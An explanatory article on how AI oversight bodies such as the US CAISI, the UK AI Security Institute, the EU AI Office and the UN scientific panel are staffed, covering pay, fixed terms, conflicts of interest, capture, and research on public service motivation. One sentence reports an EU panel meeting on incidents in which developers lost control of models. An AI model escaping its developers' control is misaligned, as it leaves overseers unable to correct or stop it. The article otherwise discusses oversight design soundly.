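# Staffing AI oversight bodies: pay, fixed terms and conflicts of interest among office holders

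## The bodies that oversee frontier AI developers and the terms on which people serve

An AI oversight body is an organisation that tests, advises on, supervises or helps govern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Since 2023 several governments, the European Union and the United Nations have set up oversight bodies, and Anthropic has created one for itself. The office holders of these bodies are their heads, board members, trustees, expert advisers and staff. Some hold salaried civil service posts. Others work part-time without pay and keep a job elsewhere, in a few cases at a large technology company.

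### What the bodies can do

A government testing institute examines models and reports what it finds. The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department that began as the US AI Safety Institute and took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that its scientists examine unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, and that their work includes studying whether hostile users could get help with chemical or biological weapons. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work inside a government department. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to figures in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

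Neither institute can forbid a release. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days, according to *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), but it used an export-control directive, which its testers have no power to issue. The testers also depend on the companies for access to the models. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes this access as granted at a company's own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. Tabassi is a former chief AI adviser at the institute that houses CAISI.

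A regulator can compel developers to comply. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Act allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An official with a private stake in such a decision can do harm more directly than an adviser with the same stake, who would first have to persuade someone.

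The EU's scientific panel has 60 experts. According to the European Commission, they alert the AI Office to systemic risks and advise it on how to classify and evaluate general-purpose models. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is further removed from enforcement. Once a year it summarises existing research for governments, without prescribing what they should do.

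Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works within the company's structure. Its trustees elect members of Anthropic's board, so any influence they have comes through the directors they choose.

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced the US Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials to coordinate federal AI policy. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

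In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Companies would submit models for testing up to thirty days before release, at first voluntarily. FINRA's rules require governors from outside the industry to outnumber those from within it, but Nguyen and colleagues note a worry that the outside governors can acquire conflicts of interest of their own, making the majority less independent even if its size doesn't change.

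### The five parts of an appointment

The terms on which anyone serves in these bodies come down to five choices.

- **Pay** runs from a full salary through daily fees to refunded expenses or nothing at all. An unpaid appointment is one for which the body itself pays no salary; the office holder's regular employer may be paying for the hours.
- **Length** is either open-ended or a fixed term, which ends on a set date.
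- **Reappointment** covers whether an office holder may serve again and who decides.
- **Dismissal** covers who may remove an office holder early, and on what grounds.
- **Outside interests** are the other jobs, consulting contracts and shareholdings that an office holder may keep. A body can bar them, permit them on condition of disclosure, or leave the matter alone.

Unpaid, short and rotating service are different arrangements, though much discussion of part-time public service confuses them. "Unpaid" describes the pay, "short" the length of service, and "rotating" a plan to replace or reassign people at set intervals. A seat on the UN panel is unpaid but lasts three years. The directorship of CAISI is a salaried federal job, and two people left it within about three months in 2026, so their service was short but not part of a planned rotation. Under American law, a special government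 employee is an appointee expected to serve at most 130 days in any 365, with or without a salary. The venture capitalist David Sacks was the White House's AI czar under this arrangement and left when his allotted time ran out, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. An inspectorate can rotate its staff among the companies they inspect every few years while keeping them all in service on full pay.

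Keeping the words distinct matters when interpreting evidence. If unpaid board members turned out to prepare less thoroughly than paid ones, that would be a reason to pay them, but not a reason to avoid two-year terms.

### The UN panel's terms

The UN panel shows how the five choices combine and how many of them a founding text can leave open. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a panel of 40 members who serve for three years in their personal capacity, not as delegates of a government or an employer. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* described membership as a "non-remunerated position". The Secretary-General drew up a list from the applicants, and the General Assembly appointed the people on it. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and employees of the UN system may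 not serve.

The panel's 40 members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre, so all the seats fall vacant on the same day. The resolution has no rule on dismissal and none on reappointment, so the General Assembly could keep every member or start afresh. The United Nations calls the panel a standing mechanism, in contrast to the temporary advisory body that recommended it in 2024. However, the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference at a review in 2027, before the members' appointments are due to end.

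Candidates had to commit to taking a substantial part in meetings, drafting and reviewing. The UN pays members no salary, so they need other income, and for some it comes from a technology company. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four members, out of 40, whose main job is at a large American technology firm.

The General Assembly relied on disclosure, although a stricter model was available. Candidates had to declare financial, professional and personal interests when they were nominated, and those appointed must keep their declarations up to date. The resolution does not require anyone to publish them. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended a core committee of 15 to 20 experts on two-year renewable terms. It would have excluded anyone who currently worked for a government or a company, or who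 earned significant consulting fees from either, but not former employees.

Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of individual members' interests in the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026, and no amounts or conditions for the money given by Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Other scientific bodies vary in what they disclose. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory body that proposed the UN panel, so the complaint does not come from opponents of the idea.

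The gap may still close, because the panel's leadership has to write its rules of procedure. At the climate panel, governments decide such rules in plenary, including those on conflicts of interest. Oweke explains that at the UN's AI panel, two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs write the rules. These leaders are all members of the panel, so they will be writing the rules for managing their own interests.

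### The terms compared

The table is current as of late 2026. "Unpublished" means that the responsible authority has not released the term. A dash means that the point remains open, though a rule may well exist.

| Body | Pay | Length | Reappointment | Dismissal | Outside interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (now CAISSI), United States | Federal salary | No statutory term for the director; an acting head since July 2026 | Does not arise without a fixed term | The administration removed a director within days in April 2026 | Federal conflict-of-interest law applies |
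| UK AI Security Institute | Civil service salary | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Employment law and civil service rules | Outside work that could conflict needs permission |
| EU AI Office | EU salary | Permanent for officials, fixed for contract staff | Renewal of contracts within legal limits | On grounds in the EU's staff rules | Outside work needs permission |
| EU scientific panel | No figure on the Commission's page | 24 months | Renewable | — | Allowed; the Commission publishes declarations |
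| UN scientific panel on AI | None | Three years, to 11 February 2029 | No rule in the founding resolution | No rule in the founding resolution | Allowed with disclosure; individual declarations unpublished as of July 2026 |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Unpublished; its leaders hold other federal posts | Unpublished; a report is due within 120 days | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished for participants from outside government |
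| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (terms as announced in 2023) | — | One year | Trustees elect trustees | — | No financial stake in Anthropic |

The entries for the Super Intelligence Force are based on little information. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes that the White House has released few details, and takes the 120-day deadline and the list of members from media reports of a charter. The list includes two people from outside government, Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

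### Who serves, from what motive, and in whose debt

Terms of appointment can be judged by who will accept them, how serving affects those people's motives, and whom they depend on while in office.

Willingness to serve depends partly on what a person could earn in the best alternative job. People able to test frontier models could earn a lot elsewhere, because the expertise is concentrated in private companies. Unpaid seats suit people who already have an income. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Trump has asked for a report on AI risks, is made up of volunteers. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) found that almost all of the first 13 were current or former chief executives of major technology companies. Such people can afford to serve unpaid, but the president picked them, so the roster does not show that the lack of a salary kept others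 away.

Motives are harder to observe. Public service motivation is the willingness to do public work for its own sake or for the benefit of others. An engineer acts on it when she takes a pay cut to test models for a government because she thinks the testing matters. Another engineer might make the same move for the contacts and to improve her CV, and the two would look alike from outside. Service may strengthen this motivation or wear it down. Payment may also weaken it, an effect that economists and psychologists call crowding out. No one can settle either question from the terms of an appointment alone, and most of the relevant studies concern other public offices.

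A conflict of interest is a private interest that could bias an official decision, whether or not it does. For example, a panel member paid by a technology firm has a conflict whenever the panel assesses that firm's products. The interest need not be financial. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict over an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

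The revolving door is the movement of people between an oversight body and the firms it oversees. Collin Burns lost the directorship of CAISI in April 2026 after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Nguyen and colleagues worry about people moving from oversight bodies to developers, and want careers and conflict rules that would stop evaluators from treating public work as a step towards a job with a developer.

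Capture is a more serious charge than either. An oversight body is captured when it regularly serves the industry it oversees instead of the public, so one conflicted member or one lenient report does not establish capture. A testing institute that toned down report after report to spare developers embarrassment would be captured. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press in a report that ABC News carried in November 2026 that the White House had recently asked officials at CAISI to report to it informally. Critics of the arrangement worried that the centre might mute its findings in deference to the industry. They described a risk, not a record of softened findings, but the centre had by then stopped publishing the reports that outsiders could have used to check. Others thought that a closer tie to the president might bring the centre more standing and more money.

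## How pay decides who takes the job

A candidate for a post in an oversight body has three amounts to weigh. One is the salary, *w*. Another is her outside option, *v*, which is what she could earn in the best alternative job. The last, *m*, is the money value of her motivation: the largest pay cut she would take for the sake of the work. If she can hold only one of the two jobs, she accepts the public one when

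*w* + *m* ≥ *v*

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts *v* at roughly $1 million a year for a high-quality AI engineer. He proposes that an industry-funded regulator pay such salaries, because Congress does not let civil servants earn them. An engineer with this outside option who took a government post at $150,000 would give up $850,000 a year, or $4.25 million over five years, ignoring tax and investment returns. She would accept only if doing the work were worth at least $850,000 a year to her.

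Now suppose a government offers her an unpaid seat on a panel that meets a few days a year, and she can keep her job and her million. The right-hand side of the condition should now contain only the income she would lose by serving, which is close to nothing, so almost any positive *m* satisfies it, including a mild wish for public recognition. Her acceptance is good evidence that she has an income compatible with part-time public service, but poor evidence of devotion. An equally devoted engineer whose employer forbids outside work cannot take the seat.

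Low pay for full-time work is not a reliable test of devotion. One engineer might be able to earn $1 million elsewhere and be willing to give up $300,000 a year to work on safety testing, while another could earn $160,000 and would give up $20,000. At a salary of $150,000, the second would accept and the first would decline, despite being willing to give up fifteen times as much. At $700,000 both would accept, but so would many people with no interest in the work, and the recruiter would need another way to tell them apart.

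The size of *m* also depends on wealth. Someone who has already sold several million dollars' worth of a developer's shares can forgo $850,000 more easily than a colleague who has the same convictions and a mortgage. *m* includes a desire for influence as well as concern for the public.

### Recruitment at the EU AI Office

After Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, it tried to hire four AI experts. Reuters reported in 2024 that a dozen candidates had dropped out over pay and other issues.

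The EU AI Office, which has far greater powers over frontier developers, has had similar trouble. Its advertised salaries in 2025 ranged from $55,000 to $120,000 and were lightly taxed, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said these were good salaries in almost any other sector but did not compete with pay in AI. The EU's rigid pay scales make it hard for managers to offer a sought-after candidate more.

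The office has grown slowly. Transformer counted more than 125 staff in 2025 and reported a plan to recruit another 35 by the end of that year. In August 2026 a Commission official gave a total of about 145, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. That is a net gain of about 20 over most of a year. These totals don't show how many people the office hired, because they leave out departures.

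Only a minority of these people work on the most capable models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament in 2026 that the AI safety unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. Dagens PS cited an estimate of about 35 from the AI researcher Théophile Touzet, and put the likely need at more than 150. The counts differ slightly, possibly because they cover different jobs. In September the New York Times reported that the safety unit still had only about 40 people and that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

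AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the AI Office was expanding by 38 people. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 enforcement jobs during 2027, if the budget allows. It offered one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. Neither source shows that anyone had started work.

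A separate competition for permanent officials across the EU institutions has 240 places for AI specialists. Their pay starts at €8,911 a month (about €107,000 a year), according to insider.gr's *Κομισιόν*. Applicants must first take tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning, which may put off an engineer with a competing offer.

Pay is only part of the office's difficulty in recruiting. Recruits must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring takes months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and Transformer found the post still vacant the following autumn. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist,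 according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

Some well-qualified people did accept the salaries on offer. The safety unit's early recruits included Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, and Simon Möller, who left Google. The acceptance condition allows for such people, but they are rare, and an office that needs a hundred can't plan on finding them all.

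### Why the British institute can pay more

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a larger technical team than the EU AI Office. Its June 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*, put its staff at about 200, more than 100 of them technical. *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, a March 2026 advert under its old name, the AI Safety Institute, put the total at around 250. In May, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported roughly 100, but may have counted only technical staff. The drop from 250 to 200 has no published explanation, and could reflect departures or a different way of counting secondees and contractors.

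The institute pays its technical staff more than the civil service normally would by adding an allowance to an ordinary civil service salary. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, with a deadline of 30 September 2026, sets out the sums for researchers who attack the safeguards of frontier models:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
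| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

At the top level, the allowance is nearly half of total pay. Staff can spend it as they like, but the employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to base salary. The institute justifies the arrangement by saying the work requires deep expertise in frontier AI, and it places these jobs outside the pay framework that covers other digital and data specialists in government. Non-technical staff do not get the same terms.

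The institute could afford the allowance because it had money and political backing. It began with £100 million, more than double the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Center for Future Generations figures cited by Transformer. By May 2026, its government backing had reached £360 million, according to the New York Times. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that ministers announced a further £120 million in October.

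A separate concession lets the AI Security Institute hire quickly. British civil servants normally get their jobs through open competition, but the law lets a regulator, the Civil Service Commission, grant exceptions. The commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the institute asked for help in 2024 because its candidates were used to going from application to first day in about a week. The commission devised "class approvals", which let the institute fill a limited number of posts of a given type without seeking permission for each. In return, the institute had to interview candidates on both technical skill and behaviour and report on its use of the exceptions. The institute can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor visas, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*.

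Even the top of the British scale, £145,000, is far below the market. It is about $193,000 at the exchange rate implied by the New York Times' figures, less than a fifth of Thomas's benchmark. That comparison overstates the sacrifice for someone who would otherwise take an ordinary London technology job. Higher pay can also change who accepts, even when it remains well below the market rate. An engineer with an outside offer of $250,000 who would take up to $60,000 a year less to do the work would turn down $120,000, the top of the EU's advertised range in 2025, but accept $193,000.

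Recruits with the best outside offers have to value the work enough to accept lower pay. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, chose it over a technology job in San Francisco. Ian Hogarth, then the institute's chair, told Reuters in 2024 that its experts were "seeking more than a high salary". Hogarth had an interest in saying so, but it must be true of any recruit who really had a million-dollar alternative. The institute tries to attract such people with adverts that list influence on government and early access to unreleased models before the salary.

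Higher pay has not solved the problem of keeping staff. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised a £44,620 job developing "non-standard reward approaches". The advert, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, described pay and retention as top priorities for the institute's leaders. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined from DeepMind, has since left as chief scientist, though he wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he would continue as an adviser. This evidence does not show that he left because of pay.

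Comparing London with Brussels cannot isolate the effect of pay either. At least two people moved from the EU AI Office to the British institute in 2025, as one would expect if pay mattered, but the institute also hires faster, recruits more widely and does more research. Isolating the effect would require changing the salary while holding the rest of the job constant.

### Experiments on pay and selection

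Economists have done this for more ordinary public jobs, by varying the advertisement at random and comparing who applied.

For *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi worked with a Mexican federal programme that was hiring community development agents for poor municipalities. Some recruitment sites advertised 5,000 pesos a month and others 3,750. The higher salary attracted applicants who had earned more in their previous jobs and scored higher on both an intelligence test and a questionnaire about public service motivation. It also raised the acceptance rate for job offers by about 15 percentage points. Candidates were more reluctant to take posts in distant or troubled municipalities, but higher pay partly overcame this reluctance.

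In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) found nearly the opposite in Uganda. The development organisation BRAC was recruiting village health promoters, a new position whose holders would earn money partly by selling health products. Across 315 villages, recruiters quoted different expected earnings, all within the range that promoters could actually make. Higher figures attracted more applicants and made BRAC more likely to fill the post. But they put off people with strong prosocial preferences, who took high earnings as a sign that the job did less for the community. This hurt BRAC because the most socially motivated recruits stayed longer and performed better.

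*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera, Davenport and Lee, 2020) describes an experiment that varied the emphasis on career prospects instead of pay. During a national drive to recruit community health workers in Zambia, posters in some districts stressed career advancement, and posters elsewhere stressed service to the community. The job and the salary were the same. The career posters attracted applicants who were less prosocial on average, but only because the less talented applicants were less prosocial. The strongest applicants, whom the selection panels hired, were more talented than their counterparts in the other districts and just as prosocial. They made 29% more household visits than those hired elsewhere, and the share of underweight children in their areas fell by 25%.

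The acceptance condition helps explain how all three results can be right. Among people with the same outside option, a higher salary leads some who care less about the work to accept. It also attracts people with better outside options, some of whom may care a great deal. Average motivation can therefore rise or fall, depending on whether earning power and motivation tend to go together among potential applicants. The Mexican results fit a pool in which people with higher earning power also tend to be more motivated.

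In Uganda, pay also changed what candidates believed about the work. The job was new to them and they used the earnings to guess at its purpose, so a higher *w* reduced *m* for the people BRAC most wanted. This effect should be weaker where candidates already know what the job is for. In Zambia, the effect of pay also depended on whom the recruiters chose. Lower average quality among applicants does little harm if a panel can identify the best of them, but it does considerable harm if there are few applicants or if motivation is hard to observe.

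Measurement may also explain some of the disagreement. Dal Bó and colleagues relied on a questionnaire completed by job applicants, who had a reason to exaggerate their public spirit. It is less clear why applicants for the higher-paid jobs would have exaggerated more, unless they wanted the job more.

Evidence from elected office suggests that higher pay attracts more competent people. In *Do Better Paid Politicians Perform Better?*, Gagliarducci and Nannicini (2013) studied an Italian rule that raises a mayor's salary by roughly 30% when a town reaches 5,000 inhabitants. Towns just above and just below that threshold are otherwise much alike. The better-paid posts attracted better-educated candidates, and the winners ran leaner administrations. Mayors might also have performed better because they wanted to keep a well-paid job. Gagliarducci and Nannicini separated this effect from selection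 by using the limit of two consecutive terms, which prevents second-term mayors from seeking immediate re-election. They found that most of the improvement came from who held the office. However, leaner administration is a debatable measure of success, and it would be the wrong one for a testing institute short of staff.

These findings apply only in part to AI oversight. The salaries compared within Mexico and within Italy differed by about a third, whereas the best-paid AI engineers would take a pay cut of four-fifths or more. No experiment shows whether doubling a government salary would attract them, or what kind of person would come. The lesson about selection panels applies more readily. The British institute puts technical candidates through a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview and a conversation with senior leaders, so it has some means of rejecting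 capable people who care only about the money. Ability is easier to judge this way than motives, because candidates for a safety job know which motives they should claim.

### Unpaid office and private wealth

The case for not paying office holders is much older than these studies. In June 1787 Benjamin Franklin proposed to the convention drafting the United States Constitution that the executive should receive expenses but no salary. He argued that two passions, ambition and avarice, govern men's affairs and are most dangerous when a single office satisfies both. If a post of honour also became a source of profit, he said, the people who fought for it would be "the bold and the violent" instead of the wise and moderate. He expected good candidates to serve anyway, and cited English sheriffs, Quakers who settled disputes in committee without pay, and George Washington, who had commanded the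 army for eight years without a salary. The delegates postponed the motion, and the Constitution they wrote provides for a paid president.

Franklin's proposal sets *w* at zero and relies on *m* alone to attract candidates. But *m* includes ambition, so of the two passions he warns about, removing the salary deters only avarice. His best example, Washington, also weakens his case, because Washington owned a large estate and could collect income from it while he served. The salary he refused was small relative to his means, and a talented officer with no property could not have done the same.

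Max Weber generalized this objection in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*. He distinguished living "for" politics from living "off" it, and argued that a state led by people who live for politics but not off it will necessarily recruit its leaders from the wealthy. He did not think wealth made these leaders disinterested, since rich office holders have often used power to become richer. Weber also saw that office holders needed to be free to leave their other work, as well as having money. A landlord living on rents could leave his affairs for months, and a lawyer could arrange his practice around politics, but a factory owner or a doctor could not get away.

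Who serves on an unpaid AI panel also depends on who can spare the time. A professor on a university salary can often make room for meetings, as can a senior executive whose company sees some value in the seat. An engineer in the middle of a training run or a researcher on short-term grants may know more about current models but be unable to attend.

In 1838 the Chartists, a British working-class reform movement, demanded pay for members of Parliament so that a tradesman or labourer could afford to sit. When Labour politicians later began to enter the House of Commons in numbers, many lived on money from their trade unions, until a court ruling in 1909 stopped unions from spending their funds in this way. Two years later the Commons voted its members £400 a year. David Lloyd George, the chancellor, described the sum as an allowance to let in capable men who lacked private means, and denied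 that it was a reward for service. As the union-funded members show, an unpaid office can go to people who are not rich but are supported by an outside organisation, which then has leverage over them.

Paying office holders removes a barrier for people without money, but it does not guarantee that they will get the job. *Does Paying Politicians More Promote Economic Diversity in Legislatures?* (Carnes and Hansen, 2016) compared American state legislatures and found that higher salaries did not bring in more working-class members. Higher pay seemed to make office more attractive to professionals who were already well paid. If the same holds for AI oversight, a good salary will help a testing institute hire engineers but do much less to bring ordinary members of the public onto a board meant to represent them.

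## The argument that public service motivation grows through use

So far we have treated *m*, the money value of a candidate's motivation, as something she brings to the job, but serving might change it. A long line of moral philosophers has held that public service strengthens the wish to serve, in which case a government can enlarge its supply of willing people by asking more of them. Several prominent economists have leaned towards the view that service uses up that wish, in which case a government that asks too often will run out of willing people.

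### Goodwill as a scarce resource

Dennis Robertson, a Cambridge economist, gave the classic statement of the economists' view in a 1954 lecture at Columbia University. Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2020) reproduces a passage in which he described a permanent tension in everyone between acquisitive and benevolent instincts. He said the preacher tells people to put benevolence first, while the economist has the humbler job of giving a "warning bark" when a policy increases the tension unnecessarily. Robertson concluded, in a line Cafe Hayek also reprints, that economists who do this well help to economize "that scarce resource Love".

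Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate in economics, took the same view in 1972, in a reply to a book on blood donation by the social policy scholar Richard Titmuss. Arrow preferred to rely on ethics only where prices fail, because he did not want society to squander its "scarce resources of altruistic motivation" (quoted in Singer, *Altruism and Commerce*, 1973).

Goodwill may be too scarce today to fill every post, even if everyone who serves ends up more motivated than before. Robertson's lecture is compatible with this claim, since he wanted love used fully as well as thriftily. Arrow went further and treated altruism as a stock that shrinks with use. Singer objected that Arrow gave no evidence or theory for this.

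The modest claim is enough to justify salaries at a body like the EU AI Office. The office is short of specialists now and doesn't have time to find out whether service would make reluctant engineers more public-spirited.

### Civic virtue as a habit

Aristotle held that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. He also warned that playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones, a point that modern versions of the argument tend to omit. Practice strengthens whatever habits a person exercises, so an adviser who spends three years approving reports without reading them strengthens the habit of doing so.

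Rousseau applied the idea to whole states. In *The Social Contract* (1762) he wrote that a state is close to ruin once its citizens would rather serve "with their money than with their person". He was objecting to citizens who pay others to serve in their place, although people often cite the line in favour of unpaid service. Taxpayers do the same when they fund a salaried testing institute to watch over frontier developers for them, and they would take no more part in public life if its experts worked unpaid.

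In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), Titmuss supported the argument with data comparing blood collection in Britain, where donors were unpaid, with collection in countries that paid them. Singer summarises the figures. In England and Wales, donations rose by 277% between 1948 and 1968 and kept up with demand. In the United States, banks that relied mainly on unpaid donors collected less blood in 1967 than in 1961, while those that mostly paid collected more. In New York, voluntary community donations fell from 20% of supplies in 1956 to 1% in 1966. Japan began paying donors around 1951, and by the time Titmuss wrote, it was paying for 98% of its blood and had a critical shortage.

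Singer conceded that the comparison was inconclusive, because the countries differed in many ways besides payment. It also provides little evidence that giving makes people more generous. The British totals could have risen because new people gave blood, without any donor becoming keener. The American and Japanese declines, if payment caused them, show only that payment discourages giving.

Singer based his claim about habit mainly on his own experience of finding it easier to be generous when the people around him expected it. He also cited experiments in which people were more likely to help a stranger if they had just seen someone else do so. These experiments are evidence that people follow examples, which is a different mechanism from practice. That would be a reason to make public service visible, whoever performs it.

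Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, later wrote that altruism and civic spirit might resemble either a commodity that runs down with use or a muscle that grows stronger with exercise. He favoured the muscle, and asked whether a couple who rationed their affection for fear of exhausting it would end up with more. But muscles also tire, and overloading can injure them.

In *Against Parsimony* (1984), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that civic spirit withers when a society uses it too little, and becomes scarce again when leaders preach it and rely on it to excess. He added that nobody knows where these two thresholds lie, and that they shift.

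This seems the most plausible version of the argument, and also the hardest to apply. A panel that meets for a few days a year may require too little of its members to strengthen their public service motivation. A full-time job at an 80% pay cut, held for years, may require too much. Hirschman's account gives no guidance on how much sacrifice to ask for between those extremes.

### Offices designed for knaves

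A related dispute concerns the rules that bind people once they are in office. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), David Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a government should assume every man is a knave who pursues only his private interest. Hume thought the designer should use that interest to make each man serve the public.

Hume thought it odd that a maxim could be "true in politics" and yet "false in fact". He explained this by arguing that honour restrains individuals better than groups. A man who behaves badly on behalf of his party can count on its approval, and he soon learns to ignore his opponents. Also, once self-interest sways more than half the members of a body that decides by majority vote, the body will act as if none of them were honest. This reasoning applies better to a board or panel than to a lone official. If most of a panel came from the same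 few companies, its members could excuse one another's leniency.

Institutions designed for knaves can use rewards instead of punishment. In Hume's main example, the Crown's power to give out offices protected the constitution because it gave members of the House of Commons personal reasons not to seize all power for the House. Similarly, a secure and well-paid post gives a selfish inspector something to lose.

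*Trusting Constitutions* (Frey, Stutzer and Benz, 2001) mentions another common defence of strict rules, which is that a few abuses can do disproportionate harm, so it makes sense to plan for the worst office holder rather than the average one. This argument has some force in AI oversight, where one corrupt tester could leak the weaknesses of an unreleased model.

In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997), the Swiss economist Bruno Frey nevertheless argued that such rules could defeat themselves, because laws based on distrust damage the goodwill on which compliance partly depends. Frey and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. People who feel controlled rely on the rule instead of their own conscience, and people whose good faith goes unrecognised lose self-esteem and, with it, motivation. A rule can instead strengthen motivation if people find it supportive,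 which is more likely when they take part in the decision. The damage is worse when they deal closely with whoever enforces the rule.

The evidence comes from Swiss taxpayers. In the cantons where citizens had the most say through referendums and public meetings, the share of income people hid was 7.7 percentage points below the average, after allowing for differences such as tax rates and incomes. The frequency of audits made no statistically significant difference. But cantons that hold more referendums may also differ in ways the analysis did not account for. The analysis also did not cover rules on what officials may own or whom they may work for, so it is weak support for relaxing those rules.

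Frey wanted to keep rules strict enough to deter exploitation while still conveying trust, but these aims can conflict. They do at the UN's AI panel, whose leaders write its rules. If Frey is right, members should be more willing to follow rules that some of them wrote, but on Hume's view, interested parties are drafting their own restraints. As a possible compromise, an outside authority could decide which interests members may hold, and the members could decide how they declare interests and stand aside.

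The British social policy scholar Julian Le Grand (1997), in *Knights, Knaves or Pawns?*, called public-spirited people knights, self-interested people knaves and passive people pawns. Policies designed for knights can fail badly if most people are knaves, as Hume feared, and policies designed for knaves can suppress the generosity of knights, as Titmuss feared. Le Grand thought governments had adopted each assumption in turn without evidence, and he called for "robust" policies that would work under either. He did not regard the types as fixed. The World Bank's *Fear, greed or altruism*, an account of one of his talks, reports that badly designed incentives can turn knights into knaves.

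The UK AI Security Institute's pay terms are close to a robust policy. Its allowance appeals to knaves and lets knights afford to do the work. A ban on shares in frontier developers could also be robust if it covered everyone from the day of appointment. It would stop knaves from profiting, and knights would have less reason to take it as an accusation than if their manager had singled them out.

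### Four premises and the policies they support

The case for unpaid or rotating service usually runs several claims together. Separated, they are:

1. Doing public service makes a person more willing to do it again.
2. Paying a person for public service makes her less willing to do it for its own sake.
3. These changes last.
4. They occur in expert offices as well as in blood donation and ordinary citizenship.

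The first premise supports rotating many people through office, equally whether or not they receive a salary. Only the second premise counts against pay, so a government that accepted the first and rejected the second could pay everyone generously. Someone could also accept the second premise and think that office holders should serve for life.

| Policy | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Rotate many people through office, paid or unpaid | Service builds motivation, and the gain outlasts the term |
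| Keep the same people in office for longer | Service goes on building motivation year after year |
| Withhold pay | Pay weakens motivation, and this costs more than the pay achieves |
| Relax rules on outside interests | Distrustful rules weaken motivation, and this costs more than the abuses they prevent |

Each row also assumes that the effect holds for expert office.

The first two policies compete, although the same premise supports both. A government that can fund ten years of service could appoint ten people for a year each or one person for ten years. The ten short appointments produce a larger total gain in motivation if most of the gain comes in the first year, but almost none if it appears only after several years of responsibility. Neither Aristotle nor Sandel settles which is right. The choice also depends on the government's aim, since ten public-spirited former officials may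 be good for the country, but the oversight body keeps only whoever is serving now.

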